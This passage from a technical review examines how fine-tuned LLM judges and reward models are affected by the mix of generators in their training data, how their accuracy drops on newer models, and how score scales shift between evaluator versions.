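*Tulu 3* (2024) doesn't isolate the effect of using several generators, because none of its reported tests varied only their number. Its pipeline drew four generators at random for each prompt. Replacing the answers and labels in existing datasets with new ones improved the trained models, but this changed both the generators and the judge. Including answers from the model being trained also helped, but this changed which models wrote the answers.

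### What carries over to evaluators

Melikidze and colleagues got both their best DPO-trained writer and their worst reward model from the Qwen3 pair. A benchmark gain for a DPO-trained writer is therefore weak evidence about the quality of an evaluator trained on the same pairs.

Benchmark scores may also fail to reflect changes in how strongly authorship predicts the label. Geng and colleagues' original labels always preferred the larger Qwen2.5 model's answer. When they had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs, it preferred that answer 80.5% of the time. The trained writer's average score barely changed, from 63.4 to 62.9, so any reduction in harm from the authorship cue didn't show up in the benchmarks.

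Evidence from trained evaluators is scarcer. Neither the reward-model comparison by Melikidze's team nor TrueTeacher isolated the effect of the number of generators. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) describes training a detector of made-up content on a mix of text from several generators, because a detector trained on one model's text may not work on another's. The mixing is meant to make the detector robust to other generators more than neutral between them.

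No known study has trained some evaluators on data from one generator or one pair of generators, trained others on the same amount of data from several, and compared whether their errors favour particular generators. The claim that mixing generators makes an evaluator neutral is therefore based on the mathematics of the loss and on indirect evidence.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test should vary the number of generators separately from how well authorship predicts the label. Four training sets would be enough, all with the same prompts and number of pairs, and each pair containing one right and one wrong answer.

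| | Authorship predicts every label | Authorship predicts no label |
|---|---|---|
| Two generators | A writes all the right answers and B all the wrong ones | A and B each write half of the right answers |
| Eight generators | Four models, including A, write all the right answers and four, including B, all the wrong ones | Every model wins half its pairs against each of the others |

A program would check the answers, so that a teacher's taste doesn't affect the labels. The generators should be of similar ability, and each must produce both right and wrong answers to the same prompts. If each of the eight models has a 50% chance of solving a problem and tries it eight times, all eight will produce both kinds of answer on 94% of prompts. If the chance is 80%, that share falls to 23%. The researchers should therefore choose problems that are of medium difficulty for the generators and hard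 enough that the evaluator can't solve them all.

Researchers would train the same base model on each set at least three times, then measure Error Bias between A and B on new pairs in which A and B win equally often. If the two evaluators' errors are independent, finding a five-point difference in Error Bias between them takes about 2,200 pairs of each kind, twice as many as finding a five-point bias in one evaluator. Researchers should also report the total error rate.

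If the evaluators in the left column favour A equally and those in the right column don't, the bias depends on the balance of wins rather than the number of generators. If eight generators produce less bias than two even in the left column, variety makes authorship harder to exploit, as Curci and colleagues suggest. Testing on pairs from held-out generators would show whether the larger pool also makes the evaluator more robust. The researchers could then repeat the experiment on open-ended prompts with a teacher's labels, where the teacher's own preferences might undo any benefit of the balanced pool.

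## Retraining when new generators appear

Evaluators stay in use after developers release models that were not available for the training pool. Each new model is a held-out generator, often more capable than any in the pool. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy judges lose in this situation and how much retraining recovers in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

### Training on one generation and testing on the next

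The main experiment used 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers. Nine open models from 2024 and early 2025 answered each problem 20 times. The four weak models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, got 17% to 26% of their answers right, while the five strong ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 32B, got 42% to 50%. Most of the strong models are also newer, so they stand in for the next generation.

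The team built one training set from three weak generators and another from three strong ones, using the same questions in both. Each set consisted of pairs of answers from the same generator, one right and one wrong. GPT-4o, the teacher, judged each pair several times, and the team used the known answers to identify its correct judgements. They then trained three base models on these judgements in three ways: by imitation of the correct ones, by DPO with correct judgements preferred to incorrect ones, or by both at once.

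A judge scored a point only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so tossing a coin each time would give 25%. Let acc(weak → strong) be the accuracy, on strong generators' answers, of a judge trained on weak generators' answers. The study's four main measures are

FutureProof = acc(weak → strong) − acc(weak → weak)

RefreshAdvantage = acc(strong → strong) − acc(weak → strong)

BackCompatibility = acc(strong → weak) − acc(weak → weak)

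CompatibilityShift = acc(strong → weak) − acc(strong → strong)

For example, Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO on weak generators scored 39.4% on weak generators' answers and 33.9% on strong generators' answers, a FutureProof value of −5.5 points. When trained on strong generators instead, it scored 40.9% on strong generators' answers, 7.0 points higher than the model trained on weak generators (RefreshAdvantage), and 39.6% on weak generators' answers, 0.2 points higher (BackCompatibility).

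| Base model | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral 8B | Imitation | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
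| Mistral Small 24B | Imitation | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

All nine judges trained on weak generators did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on strong generators instead improved every judge's accuracy on strong generators' answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points (4.1 on average), but lowered accuracy on weak generators' answers by an average of 1.1 points. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, so chance alone could produce some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

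The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO, an error carried over from the preprint. The raw accuracies show that the gain came from Ministral 8B trained with both methods. The text also says that larger judges gain more from new data when training includes DPO. The corrected figures don't support this, since the largest judge never had the largest gain.

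### Harder texts and unfamiliar texts

Part of the loss occurs because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, not because of training. Before any training, the three base models did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on strong generators' answers than on weak generators'. The average gap was 3.5 points, almost the same as the 3.6 points that the trained judges lost. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak generators tend to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones carry an early mistake through a well-structured solution. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models all found it easier to catch errors by Claude Sonnet 4 than by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

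Training on strong answers helped much more on strong answers than on weak ones, but difficulty alone can't explain this. Subtracting BackCompatibility from RefreshAdvantage isolates the benefit of training on the generation being judged. The subtraction cancels any extra difficulty that strong answers pose for every judge, along with any general advantage they have as training material. The difference is positive in all nine settings, ranging from 2.2 to 8.8 points and averaging 5.2. It counts the benefit of matching twice, once for each generation, so a judge gained about 2.6 points on average from training on the generation it was judging.

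This benefit could come from familiarity with the newer models' style or from practice at finding their subtler mistakes. The two groups of generators differ in both respects, and the study doesn't separate their effects. A cleaner test would use a new model family that solves about as many problems as the training generators, so that only the style and the kinds of mistakes are new.

Every training set mixed models from three developers, and the strong generators were later models from the same three. Even so, training on varied models from one generation did not ensure that judges were accurate on the next. The study had no judges trained on a single generator, so it can't show whether using three reduced the loss of accuracy. It also measured only accuracy, not favouritism, because both texts in each pair came from the same generator.

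### Continued training

A developer can train the existing judge further on new texts instead of retraining from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO. They took judges trained on weak generators' answers and trained each for about 1,000 more steps on strong generators' answers, compared with 2,800 steps for retraining from scratch.

| Base model | Weak answers: old judge | Continued | Retrained | Strong answers: old judge | Continued | Retrained |
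|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

The accuracy gap between weak and strong answers narrowed for all three judges, including from 5.5 to 2.9 points for Llama. But only Llama's gap narrowed mainly because the judge got better at judging strong answers. Ministral got no better at judging strong answers and slightly worse at judging weak ones, and most of Mistral's narrowing also came from lower accuracy on weak answers. A developer who tracked only the gap would mistake this lower accuracy for progress.

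The paper concludes that continued training largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch for two of the judges. But the near-zero values in its figure measure how much continued training improved on the old judge, not how it compared with a retrained one. In the raw accuracies, retraining from scratch still beat continued training by about four points on strong answers for every judge.

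The outcome also depends on DPO's constant β, which is 1 in the table. With β at 0.1, which lets a model move further from its starting point, Ministral and Mistral were 1.7 and 3.0 points less accurate on strong answers than before the extra training. The extra training used only new texts. The team didn't test a mixture of old and new texts, which might have prevented some of the losses.

### Evidence outside mathematics

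In the conference version, Singh and colleagues repeated the main experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, business and philosophy. The effects went in the same direction in all six settings but were smaller. Judges trained on weak generators lost 0.1 to 1.8 points when evaluating answers from strong ones, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. These questions still have known answers, and no known study has repeated the full design on essays, advice or other open-ended writing.

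Studies of related questions give mixed results. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) built two versions of the same test items, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude. All seven judges were less accurate on Claude's version, by an average of 17.8 points, although GPT-4o had rated both versions as equally subtle. The ranking of the judges mostly stayed the same. An evaluator that is more accurate than others on text from current generators may therefore remain so on text from new ones, even if its accuracy falls.

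*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with a generator that changes because the evaluator, a reward model, is being used to train it. The method retrains the reward model at intervals and gives more weight to the original texts that the changed generator is now more likely to write. This improved results in summarisation and chat. The method requires the probability of each training text under the model that wrote it, which developers usually can't get for commercial generators.

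Other evaluators have worked on new generators without retraining. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers by four models, froze it and used it to train a fifth, Qwen3 1.7B. Across 25,600 answers per run, the average reward never rose above the model's true accuracy. *Chronos* (2026) trained a scorer on reasoning by Qwen3 4B. The scorer also worked well on reasoning by a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where it beat a majority vote over 128 answers. Both new generators were small, so neither result shows that an evaluator would work on a stronger generation of models without retraining.

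Machine translation provides a larger test. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (2024) reports that fine-tuned metrics continued to perform well when the translations came from large language models. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) found that metrics that compare a translation with a reference still beat language models at scoring individual passages. A reference may help because it gives the evaluator a standard that doesn't change with the generator, but few requests for essays or advice come with a reference.

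This evidence suggests that the loss varies too much between tasks and evaluators to justify retraining on a fixed schedule. Testing each new generator makes more sense.

### A routine for new generators

The developer first needs a fixed set of test prompts that never enters the training data. Singh and colleagues found that in 17 of 18 comparisons on mathematics, judges were less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, by up to 10.2 points. The untrained base models did about equally well on both sets of questions, so a test that reused training prompts would make an evaluator look better than it is.

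When a new generator appears, it answers these prompts, and a program or people label the results. The set should include pairs of the new model's own answers and pairs that compare its answers with those of older models, including some in which the older model's answer is better. The developer can estimate in advance how much the evaluator's performance is likely to drop on a new generator by leaving the newest and strongest existing generators out of training. Leaving out older ones is less useful because they are usually easier to judge.

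A fixed set of prompts eventually becomes less useful as generators improve. In 20 attempts at each MMLU-Pro question, Qwen2 7B produced both right and wrong answers for 79% of the questions, but Llama 3.3 70B did so for only 34%, largely because it got many questions right every time. The developer therefore has to add harder prompts over time, and should report results on them separately so that readers don't mistake a harder test for a worse evaluator.

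The next step is to set a threshold for retraining. A drop of a point or two is usually noise, and reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 pairs per generator. Running the untrained base model on the same pairs shows whether the new texts are simply harder. But the size of a drop doesn't reliably predict how much retraining will help. Llama trained by imitation lost 4.1 points on strong generators and regained only 0.3 through retraining, while Ministral trained with DPO lost 1.6 and gained 4.3.

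The threshold therefore works better as a trigger for a small trial than for a full retraining. A developer might set it at five points of accuracy or Error Bias and, when it is crossed, train one copy of the evaluator with some of the new generator's texts and another with the same amount of additional old text. If the first copy does clearly better on the fixed set, full retraining is worth doing.

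A provider may also change a model between releases without announcing it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreements between evaluators, and texts that score unusually high but do badly in independent checks. Changes in these measures are a reason to run the labelled test again, though they don't show whether the evaluator or the generator caused them.

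The new training set should keep the older texts. Judges trained only on strong generators lost accuracy on weak ones in six of nine settings, and the older models may still be in use or serve as baselines. The new texts need the same balancing as the original pool, since the newest model will probably win most of its pairs against older ones.

Retraining from scratch on old and new texts together is the safer default, given the four-point advantage on strong answers. Continued training takes less compute, but the developer should check that the gap narrows because accuracy on new texts rises, not because accuracy on old texts falls.

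### Comparing scores from different versions

A score of 7 from a retrained evaluator may not mean the same as a 7 from the old one. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Average scores shifted by 19 to 133 points in all five comparisons between an older model and its successor. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the pair with the largest shift, would have seen its students' average score fall by 133 points without any change in their writing.

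A fixed set of texts, called anchors, can reveal such shifts. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that because the anchors and their human labels never change, only a change in the evaluator can move their scores. Sunkavalli reliably detected four of the five shifts by rescoring 20 essays, but needed about 100 to detect the smallest. Subtracting the average shift on 100 anchors removed almost all of the false decline of 133 points, but did not remove disagreements over individual essays.

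In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) distinguish three kinds of change that need different responses. They propose testing for these changes with about 200 evaluator calls on anchor texts of known quality.

| What changed | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell texts apart | More than half of the texts get the same score, or good and flawed texts differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations | Don't use the new version |
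| Order of the texts | The two versions' rankings agree less than repeated rankings by either version | Rescore everything or keep the old version |
| Overall level | More than 10% of texts end up on the other side of the pass mark | Adjust the scores using the anchors |

The examples come from three pairs of open models that scored 300 machine-learning research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of them the same score but wrote a specific explanation for each, so reading a few explanations would not have exposed the failure. Gemma 4 gave weak proposals lower scores than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher scores, so no single correction could reconcile the two. Qwen 3.6 was mainly more lenient than Qwen 3.5, but 37% of the top-ranked proposals also changed, 12 percentage points more than when one version scored the proposals twice.

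Adjusting the level may therefore be enough for reporting averages, but not for choosing the best texts. In both studies, the researchers prompted ready-made models to act as judges. An evaluator retrained from the same base model on much of the same data might change less, though neither study tested one. Its developer can also archive the old version and run it beside the new one, whereas users of commercial judges can lose access to a model, as happened halfway through Sunkavalli's study.

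When an evaluator is trained on text from a pool of generators, developers have to check how retraining shifts its scores for each generator separately. Suppose retraining raises the scores of correct answers by 0.3 points for the older generators and by 0.8 for the newest. Subtracting the average shift would still leave the newest model with a gain of 0.5 points relative to the others. That gain could correct an earlier bias against an unfamiliar style or create a new bias in its favour, and developers can only tell which by using labelled pairs. If the developer publishes a ranking of models, the new evaluator should rescore all of their answers before anyone compares the newest model with the rest.
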